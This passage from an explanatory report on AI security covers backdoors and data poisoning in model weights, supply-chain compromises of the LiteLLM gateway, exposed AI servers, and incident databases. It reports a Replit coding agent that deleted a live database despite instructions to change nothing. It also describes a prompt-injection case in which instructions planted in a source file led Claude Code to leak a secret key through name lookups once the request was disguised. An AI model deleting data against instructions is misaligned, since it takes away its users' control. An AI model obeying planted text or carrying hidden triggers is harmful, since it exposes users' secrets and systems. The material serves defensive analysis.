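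Another approach is to detect the backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they scored a triggered case higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such a monitor could stop the first harmful action, but it would not detect the backdoor before release unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

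### Keeping the poison out

Developers can also try to stop poison before training begins. *Provenance records* list where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. They let a developer give less weight to anonymous web pages and find every model trained on a source that later turns out to be bad, but they don't show whether a document is harmless. Developers can also limit who can add or change data. This works better for fine-tuning data, company files and an agent's memory than for pretraining data, where it does little because no developer controls who publishes on the web.

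Filtering out most of the poisoned text may not be enough. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Some poison also contains nothing for a filter to recognise. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* builds on experiments in which training on harmless-looking text, such as strings of numbers, made a model favour owls. It reports that a variant of this attack defeats even unrealistically strong checks on the training data, works across different families of models and can plant backdoors.

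Anthropic still considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the developer can then examine the data and the finished model with methods the attacker may not have anticipated. The developer gains this advantage only by doing those checks, and the advantage is smaller for a company that receives a finished model without its training data.

### Is poisoning a data problem?

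All of these results come from demonstrations. Researchers poisoned models they had trained or tuned themselves, and the account of the ChatGPT flaw describes what an attacker could do but identifies no victim. These results don't support the claim that most real harm starts with data. That claim would need evidence from confirmed attacks by criminals or spies.

They do support the view that passing tests can't rule out a backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that the more practical defence is to control what an agent can do, with sandboxes, least privilege and human approval for risky commands. These controls wouldn't help much with a poisoned filter, because the harm there is in the text of an answer, and the system exists to deliver answers. A second filter trained on separate data would be a better safeguard.

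Data controls can therefore prevent poisoning, and system controls can limit the damage, but once poison is in the weights, finding and removing it requires working on the model. Companies that use a model through an online service can't do that work because they never receive the weights. They still control the files their assistant searches and, in some products, what it may save to memory.

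## What enters through models, packages and tools supplied by others?

A company that downloads a model has to trust whoever trained it. The inbox assistant also depends on many other suppliers, most of whom had no part in making the model. The table lists what the company might take from others if it ran its own copy of an open model.

| Component | What it does in the inbox assistant | What a malicious version could do |
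|---|---|---|
| Base model | Reads emails and drafts replies | Respond to a hidden trigger or, in some file formats, run code as it loads |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights that tunes the base model to the company's work | The same |
| Serving library | Loads the weights and runs the model | Read every prompt and reply |
| Dependencies | Provide functions that the other software needs | Use any access that software has |
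| Model gateway | Sends requests to models from several developers and holds a key for each | Steal the keys |
| Plug-in | Adds code or instructions to the assistant | Run commands or redirect the assistant |
| Tool server | Connects the assistant to mail and files | Copy emails to a stranger |

A company that rents a model through an online service leaves the first few components to its supplier, but it still needs software to call the service and connect it to the mail server.

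### Model files that run code

The file that holds a model's numerical weights can also contain a program. Many older models use Python's *pickle* format, which saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. These steps can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore run an attacker's commands before the model is even used.

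The *safetensors* format removes this danger by leaving out the steps. A file lists the names, sizes and positions of blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers, and the loading software only copies them into memory. PyTorch, the library behind most open models, still accepts pickle files, but since 2025 it has by default refused any step outside an approved list. These changes don't affect what the numbers do, so a backdoor learned in training works just as well from a safetensors file. Some models also come with Python setup code, and a user who lets that code run loses much of the protection.

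In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. Their pickle files opened a connection to an outside computer. The hub's scanner had missed the files, partly because they were compressed in an unusual format. The models looked more like a trial than a working campaign.

### Tool servers and invented packages

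The false Postmark connector sent email as advertised but also copied users' mail, which a company would have missed if it tested only whether the connector sent email. A legitimate tool server can also be dangerous if it contains a flaw. In April 2026, according to LiteLLM, which makes a widely used model gateway, outside researchers described a flaw in Anthropic's software kit for connecting models to tools. One part of the kit ran any command it received. LiteLLM had built on the kit, so anyone with a valid key to its gateway could have reached the flaw until LiteLLM fixed it.

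Language models that write code can also create an opening for attackers, because they sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the package's name, publish malware under it and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models across 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats, so an attacker could predict which ones to register.

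Package names invented by models are a real danger. In a 2024 experiment, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered one such name with an empty package, which drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Newer models may invent fewer names, so a better model can reduce this supply-chain risk. Ordinary software can also reduce it by letting an agent install packages only from an approved list.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

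The LiteLLM gateway is a free Python package that lets a program use models from many developers through one interface. It often holds the keys to all of those developers' services, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, and the first attack began in a different company's product.

Aqua Security makes Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known flaws. After disclosing a breach on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of cancelling them all at once. The company thinks the attackers may have stolen the new credentials using an old one that still worked, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy.

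LiteLLM ran Trivy in its *pipeline*, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in that pipeline. It didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it installed the malicious one. All its stages shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing releases. As a result, Trivy could read the credentials, although it needed only to read code.

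On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. They uploaded another 13 minutes later. Both uploads bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns about this kind of mismatch, because developers can't tell from the public code what the registry will deliver.

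The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The second version ran whenever Python started on the computer, even if no program used LiteLLM.

The model's properties made no difference, because the malware ran in the software around it and never needed to send it a prompt. A company using the model most resistant to prompt injection would have lost the same keys as one using the least resistant. Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, similarly says in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that the case was more than an abuse of model behaviour or prompt injection.

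Some of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Apache Airflow (2026), which makes software for scheduling data jobs, warned people who use its Google connector. The connector depends on a Google Cloud package whose optional evaluation tools include LiteLLM.

### Who lost what in March?

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the shorter figure would mean the packages were removed before anyone had reported them.

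The download counts differ for the same reason. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, according to Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, whereas PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer period. The rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so the length of the period explains most of the gap.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the theft had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification. Nvidia, Samsung and Salesforce are listed as potentially affected, but this doesn't establish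 that anyone got into their systems.

The confirmed number is much smaller. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, checked stolen data from several organisations and found it genuine, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026). One organisation, which he called one of the largest American technology companies, told him it had replaced its credentials long ago, but he found that nearly all the stolen credentials still worked about five months after the theft.

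### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. It began signing its container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish a release, according to *LiteLLM* in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator.

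Attackers got past all of this on 21 October. Two days later, LiteLLM traced the attack to a key leaked months earlier, after first suspecting a recently patched software flaw, as The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) explains. On 27 May someone had put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

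On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the LiteLLM organisation. The token gave access to all of LiteLLM's code, and the attacker used it to steal tokens from two more engineers. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could deliver fixes daily. The attacker started a release with one stolen account and approved it with another.

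The altered pipeline took its source code from a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen, then built, signed and published the malicious version. PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads in less than two hours. The malware again ran whenever Python started. About four and a half hours after stealing the first credentials, the attacker was testing whether they gave access to AI models on Amazon's cloud, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

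### What pins, signatures and inventories can do

We can use the two attacks to compare the usual remedies. *Pinning* means installing one exact version until somebody decides to change it. A *build attestation* is a signed record of where a package's source code came from and which system built it.

| Remedy | In March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | Kept the malware out | Kept the malware out |
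| Waiting three days before installing a new version | Would have kept it out | Would have kept it out |
| Checking the signature | Could have exposed an unsigned release, had LiteLLM been signing | Would have passed the malicious container image |
| Checking the build attestation | Could have shown that the release bypassed the pipeline | Could have exposed the wrong source repository |
| Consulting an inventory | Would have helped find affected systems afterwards | The same |

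Pinning takes little effort, yet many users hadn't done it. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had no pin that would have excluded the malicious versions, according to a count Willison cites. LiteLLM's own container image was unaffected in March because its dependencies were pinned. PyPI recommends a *lock file*, which also records a fingerprint of each package's contents, so installation fails if someone has swapped the file.

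Pinning a package to one version also keeps that version's flaws, so someone has to update the pin. Waiting a few days before each update gives others time to find malware, and PyPI suggests setting a three-day delay. The delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that identifies urgent security fixes. LiteLLM believes attackers can now use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack on those who haven't installed it. It plans to give organisations the most serious fixes privately before publishing them.

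A delay also helps only if somebody notices the malware before it ends. In March, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch raised the first alarm after he installed the package and it severely disrupted his computer. If everyone waited three days, fewer people would discover malware this way, although security companies would still scan new uploads. Less noticeable malware, such as the Postmark connector that copied emails, could go undetected for more than three days.

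How well signatures and attestations protect users depends on what users check them against. The October container image had a valid signature from LiteLLM's pipeline, but its build record named the lookalike repository. A deployer whose software accepted only "BerriAI/litellm" as the source could have rejected the image. In November LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal. That change would not have stopped the October attacker, who got the pipeline to sign the image.

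An *inventory* lists every component in a system, including those that other components bring in. For AI, it should cover models, adapters, datasets and tool servers as well as packages. It lets a company find out within minutes whether it has a version that somebody else has found to be malicious. Without an inventory, the users of Airflow's Google connector would have had to trace three layers of software to learn that they had LiteLLM. An inventory can't detect an unknown backdoor, and a company that finds a malicious version still has to replace its credentials and check that the old ones no longer work.

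### What a signature on weights proves

Developers can sign model weights the way they sign packages. If the company downloads a signed model for its inbox assistant, it can check that the file came from the named developer and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show how the model behaves. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will have signed a backdoored model without knowing it.

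A sceptical user of ordinary open-source software can go further and rebuild the package from its source code. If the project is set up so that the same code and tools always produce an identical file, any difference between the rebuilt and published files suggests that someone has tampered with one of them. Rebuilding LiteLLM from its real source code would have exposed all three malicious releases, two in March and one in October.

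This check usually isn't possible for a large model. Few developers publish all their training data, and repeating the training could cost millions of dollars. Even with the same data and code, the many processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. The order affects how the results are rounded, and these tiny differences grow during training. The second run therefore produces a similar model with different weights, so a mismatch doesn't indicate tampering. Even an exact match wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because training again on poisoned data would reproduce it.

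### Is this ordinary software risk?

Attacks on the code around a model are mostly ordinary software supply-chain attacks. The March attackers put similar malware into Telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services. In May another campaign infected more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, one of which belonged to the AI developer Mistral. The attackers seem to have taken whatever access they could get, and AI packages were a small part of what they compromised.

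LiteLLM's own flaws were also of familiar kinds. The security company Check Point found that users with minimal privileges could take over the gateway. It told ITPro, for the article *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, that the faults belonged to "well understood classes of security error". LiteLLM also had to fix an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks its users' keys, a type of flaw that programmers have known how to prevent for decades.

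AI adds to this part of the problem mainly by concentrating risk. A gateway keeps the keys to several expensive services in one place, and companies have installed gateways faster than they have learned to guard them. The usual precautions still apply, but they work less well for model weights, which nobody can read like source code or rebuild to check. Models also create a new risk by inventing package names, which an attacker can register instead of waiting for a person to mistype a real one.

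Many security companies say that attackers still concentrate on developer tools and package registries, and that poisoned weights remain mostly a laboratory demonstration. These companies sell tools for scanning packages, so independent evidence is useful. PyPI, which the non-profit Python Software Foundation supports, has published records of the March attack, and Beaumont confirmed that the stolen credentials were real. These sources support the claim about developer tools and registries for this one campaign, but they can't show what share of all attacks it represents.

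The second half rests on a lack of known cases. Researchers made the backdoors in weights described so far, and the two malicious models on Hugging Face used the file format to run code, not behaviour learned in training. But attacks through packages are easier to notice than backdoors in weights. The March malware was reported in little more than an hour, whereas a backdoor with a secret trigger could go unnoticed for years in a model that thousands of companies use.

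## How much depends on configuration and permissions?

A company can choose a well-trained model and clean components and still set them up badly. *Configuration* covers the settings of a deployment, such as who can reach it, who has to log in, what it may do and what its system prompt contains. The table shows four ways the inbox assistant could be misconfigured.

| Fault | In the inbox assistant | Usual remedy |
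|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet | Anyone can connect to the server that runs the model | A firewall or private network |
| Missing authentication | The server answers without asking who is calling | A login or secret key |
| Excessive permissions | The assistant's account can open personnel files and write to any address | A narrower account |
| Unsafe change to a behavioural setting | Someone edits the system prompt, and the assistant stops questioning new bank details | A second person's approval and a test before the change goes live |

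Some servers, such as webmail, have to be on the internet, and a login keeps strangers out. The danger is greatest when a server is open to the internet and has no login. Excessive permissions and bad prompt changes can do damage even on a private network.

### What does a scan count?

Researchers get different counts of open AI servers depending on whether they try every internet address, query a search engine that has already done so, or search public records for names that suggest an AI server.

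The company Censys scans all of IPv4, the older and more widely used internet address system. In July 2026 it found 267,915 servers with AI-related software, 63% more than nine months earlier, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026). The most common product was n8n, a tool for automating office work, with 113,926 servers. It often holds passwords and keys for the systems it connects. Censys could read the version number on 89% of these servers, and 76% of those, or about 77,000 servers, ran a version with at least one critical flaw. Censys sells tools for managing exposure, but it acknowledges that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

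Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in their academic study, *Ollama in the Wild*. They scanned almost daily for a year for Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own machine, and counted an address as exposed if it returned the expected Ollama response on the program's usual port. They found 16,059 exposed addresses on the last day, in February 2026, and 152,137 over the whole year.

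The yearly total is more than nine times the daily one because many addresses appeared only briefly. About a quarter appeared on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. A cloud server can also get a new address when it restarts, so one machine may count several times. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama hosts, but that is also a total over repeated scans, and far fewer were probably open at any one time.

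Even counts from the same week can differ widely. On 20 April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 155,423 Ollama services through a search engine for internet devices. Five days later, Xu and colleagues' own scan found 16,821 addresses, its highest count of the year. Out-of-date entries in the search engine can't explain most of the gap, since about 80% of the services that Hou and colleagues sampled responded. Double counting might explain more of it. Across all the products in Hou and colleagues' study, 6,206 of the services belonged to one domain and ran on two addresses.

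Scans also pick up machines that nobody uses for serious work. By January 2026, roughly two in five of the Ollama addresses that Xu and colleagues saw each day offered a model with only 135 million weights, which is too small for most office tasks. They take this and other patterns as a sign that people set up a server with a common model and then leave it alone. Some of these servers could be *honeypots*, decoys that researchers put online to record attacks. People running a scan can't easily distinguish a student's experiment or a decoy from a company's working system, and they can rarely see what data a server has access to.

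### How many have no login?

In 2026 the security company Intruder looked for AI servers by searching public logs of website certificates for names beginning with "ai." or "llm." and names linked to popular AI products (Marr, *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*). It found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services, which it then scanned. Most of the figures it published for services with missing logins are far smaller than one million.

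Hou and colleagues had run a similar test a year earlier, sending requests without a password to a random sample of each product.

| Product | Open without a login (Intruder) | Answered without a login (Hou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 1,652 of more than 5,200 (31%) | 309 of 384 (80%) |
| Langflow | 25 of more than 300 (8%) | Not tested |
| Flowise | 92 of more than 2,650 (3%) | Not tested |
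| Open WebUI | 24 of more than 12,000 (0.2%) | 2 of 381 (0.5%) |

The two results for Ollama differ partly because Intruder counted a server only if its model answered a greeting, whereas Hou and colleagues counted any server that fulfilled a request, such as one for a list of models. When they asked for text, 57% answered. People who give a server a name and a certificate may also take more care than those who don't. These studies can't be used to establish a trend, because they chose their servers differently. Marr says the problem is growing, because a Cisco study from September 2025 had found 18% of servers open in this way, but by the same reasoning the 57% from April 2025 would show that it had shrunk.

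The gap between products is more informative, because both studies found it. Ollama has no built-in login. Open WebUI is a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, and almost none of its servers are open to strangers. Similar people presumably install both, so the difference probably comes more from each product's default behavior than from how careful its users are.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a much bleaker figure from Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections. Only 2% of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints Mysterium found had an "HTTP authentication gate". Such a gate normally rejects a request before the visitor sees anything, but many web applications instead show everyone a login page and check the password afterwards. If Mysterium looked only for the gate, it would have counted those applications among the 98% without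 one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that strangers could use 98% of the endpoints.

A login also gives little protection if the password is widely known. The security company Wiz tried an example administrator key on 3,074 exposed copies of the LiteLLM gateway, and 294 accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). A scan that checked only for a login would have counted these gateways as protected, although a stranger could have used them to get the keys to paid AI services.

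The companies behind most of these scans sell protection against what they find. Marr's article ends with a statement that Intruder's product will detect the faults it describes, and The Hacker News published a later version as a contributed piece from a partner. Intruder's claim that AI infrastructure is worse configured than any other software it has investigated comes with no figures for the other software. The two university studies, which promote no product, confirm that thousands of Ollama servers are open to strangers, but they can't show how many belong to businesses.

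### What strangers do with an open server

Attackers do look for these servers. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found that question in a honeypot's logs. Someone was sending it to see which servers would answer, probably to use their models for free. GreyNoise, which tracks internet scanning, recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions against a decoy AI system in about four months, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace where criminals offered stolen access to models at 40 to 60% below the normal price.

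An exposed tool server can be worse than an exposed model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes authentication optional. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that a stranger who reaches an unprotected MCP server can list its tools and use them directly. If the inbox assistant's mail connector were unprotected, a thief could request the contracts through it without going through the model.

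Censys found more than 21,000 reachable MCP services in May 2026, of which about 90 advertised a tool that runs commands. In July, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin described NadMesh, a network of hijacked machines that searches for AI services and steals cloud keys from them. Its operator's control panel shows 3,811 stolen Amazon keys, but other figures on the panel are inconsistent with each other. Attempts to run commands through MCP made up only 0.78% of the attack traffic the researchers observed, while more than half targeted Docker and Jenkins, two older tools for running and building software (The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026)).

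### A permission rule that let data out

Excessive permissions are harder to see from outside, but a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how they work. The agent can read files in a project without the user's approval, but it normally needs approval to run a command. It had a built-in list of exceptions for commands considered safe enough to run without approval.

Some of those commands look up or test an internet address. To find the address, the computer sends its name to other machines, so anyone who can choose the name can hide data in it. A researcher who writes as Embrace The Red placed instructions in a source file. When Claude Code read the file, it took a secret key from the project, put it into a name that the researcher controlled and looked up the name. This sent the key off the machine without asking the user for approval. The researcher had asked Claude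 which of the approved commands could leak data, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*.

The model refused the researcher's first attempts, which asked for the key openly, and it refused to contact addresses that security testers commonly use. It complied when he disguised the request and used an ordinary address. Its refusals seem to have depended on how suspicious the request looked, while the permission rule would have approved the commands in either case.

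| Where | Possible fix | What it would have done | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layer | Train the model to ignore instructions in files | Stopped the theft whenever the model recognised the attack | Wording that the model doesn't recognise |
| Permission rule | Ask before running any command that uses the network | Given the user a chance to refuse | Users who approve without reading |
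| Network | Allow contact only with approved servers, including for name lookups | Blocked this route, whatever the model did | Leaks through the approved servers |
| Files | Keep secret keys where the agent can't read them | Protected the keys | Theft of other files |

The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested taking four commands off the list. Anthropic had fixed it by 6 June, and most users received the new version automatically. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and notes that an attacker also needed a way to put untrusted text in front of the model. Both the model and the rule had to fail for an attack to work, but the rule was quicker to fix and the fix was easier to check. The faulty list was Anthropic's default, so a company that followed every instruction could still have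 been exposed.

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more broadly from this case that an agent may not need access to every command, with any arguments, at all times. Removing four commands closed the route the researcher had found, but someone still had to judge every other command on the list.

### A new prompt for an old model

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X, even when users had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's statistics. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt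 changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

If xAI's account is right, a few lines of text changed the behaviour of a public product within hours, without any retraining, and removing them changed it back. Any safety tests xAI had run with the old prompt no longer applied to the product people were using. The weights could have been identical before and after, in which case a check on the model file would have found nothing wrong.

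The evidence comes mainly from xAI, which had an interest in calling the change unauthorised. According to SpaceDaily, Grok also generated a reply to a user stating that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic. This is some evidence that the instruction existed, because a chatbot's system prompt is part of its input. But chatbots also generate made-up explanations, and Grok had no access to information about who had approved the change.

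The remedy was ordinary control over who can change the prompts. xAI admitted that someone had got around its prompt review process and promised checks to stop employees from doing so again (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It also published Grok's system prompts and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only if the published copy matches the one in use.

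The company with the inbox assistant could have a version of this problem that is much harder to notice. If an administrator who is tired of false alarms adds a line to the prompt telling the assistant to trust invoices from known suppliers, the assistant will stop flagging invoices that a fraudster sends from a supplier's hacked account. There will be no offensive replies to alert anyone. To catch this, the company would have to treat the prompt like program code, keep a record of each change and rerun its tests before the new version goes live.

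### Why correct settings are hard

*Least privilege* is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. This rule is easier to apply to a program with one job than to an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

| Task | Read new email | Search contracts | Send email outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's emails | Yes | No | No |
| Find the late-payment clause in a contract | No | Yes | No |
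| Answer a supplier's question about its contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last task needs all three permissions, and a thief needs the same three to steal contracts by email. An assistant with one fixed account must have all three all day, including while it summarises emails from strangers.

Permissions are easier to set for phone apps than for agents. An app's developer knows roughly what the app does and can list the permissions it needs when someone installs it. An agent's user describes the task in a sentence, and the task may change along the way, so the agent's permissions should change too. The position paper argues that agents need a mechanism to work out the right permissions from that sentence, reliably enough that an attacker can't influence the result.

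Most people keep the default settings, which often favour convenience, and never adjust permissions for each task. When someone installs Ollama directly, it accepts connections only from the same machine. The standard Docker instructions make it listen on every network connection, which can expose it to the whole internet on a cloud server without a firewall. Many tutorials recommend the same setting so that other devices can connect. In lab tests, Marr found other products that gave every visitor an administrator's account on a fresh installation, or came with a fixed password in their example files.

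Few people correct the settings or update the software later. Xu and colleagues took the addresses that ran an Ollama version with one of five known flaws and rechecked them at the end of their study. Between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Many others had disappeared, and new ones had appeared running outdated versions. Writing to each owner would therefore achieve little. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers add authentication to their instructions for remote access and that hosting companies warn customers whose servers are open. Ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of all the study's observations, so a few firms could reach a large share of the owners.

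Asking the user before each risky action seems to remove the need to predict what a task will require, but the position paper warns that people may not understand a request and may approve something malicious. They may also stop reading the requests, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Two of the paper's eleven attacks involve some kind of human mistake, but the cases were chosen, so they can't show how often people approve requests out of habit.

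If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, its user will see about 12,500 requests in a working year, of which perhaps one or none will be malicious. Approving will be right nearly every time, so the user may stop reading most requests carefully. If she reads one in five carefully and approves the rest, the approval step would stop only 20% of attacks, even if she recognised every attack she read carefully. That is a weaker defence than the table of fixes for Claude Code might suggest.

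A list of commands that need no approval reduces the number of requests, which is presumably why Claude Code had one, but each addition risks approving something dangerous in advance. If the inbox assistant asked before sending every email, its users would soon click "yes" without looking. They might read the question if it came up only when the assistant was about to send a file to an address the company had never written to, because that would be rare.

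## Which layer fails in recorded incidents?

Several groups have collected AI incidents, software flaws or breaches that could help test the claim that most real harm starts in the system layer, but they sort them by criteria other than the layer that failed. Most of these collections also mix events that harmed somebody with events that could have but didn't.

### What incident databases contain

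The AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near-harms, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 of the database's incidents, all involving systems in real use. The most common failures were unreliable outputs and bias, whereas academic papers often concentrate on attacks. Unreliable outputs come from the model, so a count of all harm from AI might attribute the most failures to the model layer, but that count would include more than security failures.

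*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower catalogue of 487 events, most involving AI agents, that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicate reports and required a supporting quotation for every record. They noted separately whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, counts only as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry does count as real harm a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

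In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. The table groups them by how they became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw disclosed to or by a vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of these 336 records are disclosures or demonstrations, and only three of those involved real harm. Counting all the records equally would mostly measure what researchers chose to test. One blog, Embrace The Red, is the main source for 75 records, none of which involved real harm.

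There was no attacker in 34 of the 81 harmful cases, although the dispute over AI security is mostly about attackers. Filters for jailbreaks and training against injected instructions aren't designed for a case like Replit's. Tighter permissions would have helped by preventing the agent from deleting the live database. But the agent also ignored its user's instructions, which is a failure of the model. Kumar and colleagues point out that InjecAgent, a common test of agents, would miss cases without an attacker because all 1,054 of its tasks contain an attacker's instruction.

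To find out which layer failed, we would want to know what protections were in place and what happened to them, but for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't include this information. The researchers therefore don't estimate how well any control works. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so we don't know how often two people working separately would agree.

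### Counts of software flaws

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks the dangers of applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, two leaders of that project, Lambros and Wilson (2026), compared the experts' ranking with one based on a large set of records. About 29 practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 candidate risks, but it ranked twelfth in the records. Overall, the two rankings agreed so weakly that the agreement could be due to chance.

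Prompt injection's low rank is weak evidence that people worry too much about models being fooled. About 95% of the 6,639 labelled records come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. These databases are better suited to recording a bug in a particular version of a package than a model's general tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection also ranks low because companies defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. If so, its rank would partly reflect work on defences, including work on models.

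The ranking is uncertain. Three language models sorted the records, and one of the authors checked 1,200 of them by hand and overrode the models' consensus on 553. After correction for such errors, prompt injection could rank anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. The authors call their work exploratory, and it hasn't been peer reviewed.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security advisories for software that uses language models. Most of the faults were familiar, such as programs that run commands hidden in their input. The study found no type of coding fault unique to language models.

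That result fits the view that AI security is largely ordinary software security, but a label for a coding fault leaves out the model's part in it. Suppose a program runs whatever code a model writes, and a malicious web page gets the model to write harmful code. An advisory might call this "code injection", the same label it would use for a flaw in a website with no AI. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for typically not separating flaws in ordinary program logic from flaws that arise because a language model is involved.

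### What breached companies told IBM

The best-known figures on causes come from an annual study that IBM sponsors and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of 600 organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM (2026), which covers 602 organisations, reports that the share with a breach targeting AI had risen above 20%.

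Every organisation in both samples had suffered a data breach, so the 13% with an AI breach is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. The samples also leave out the smallest and largest breaches. In the 2026 edition, breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

The 2025 report asked the organisations with AI incidents what kind they had experienced, and they could give more than one answer.

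| Kind of incident, 2025 | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
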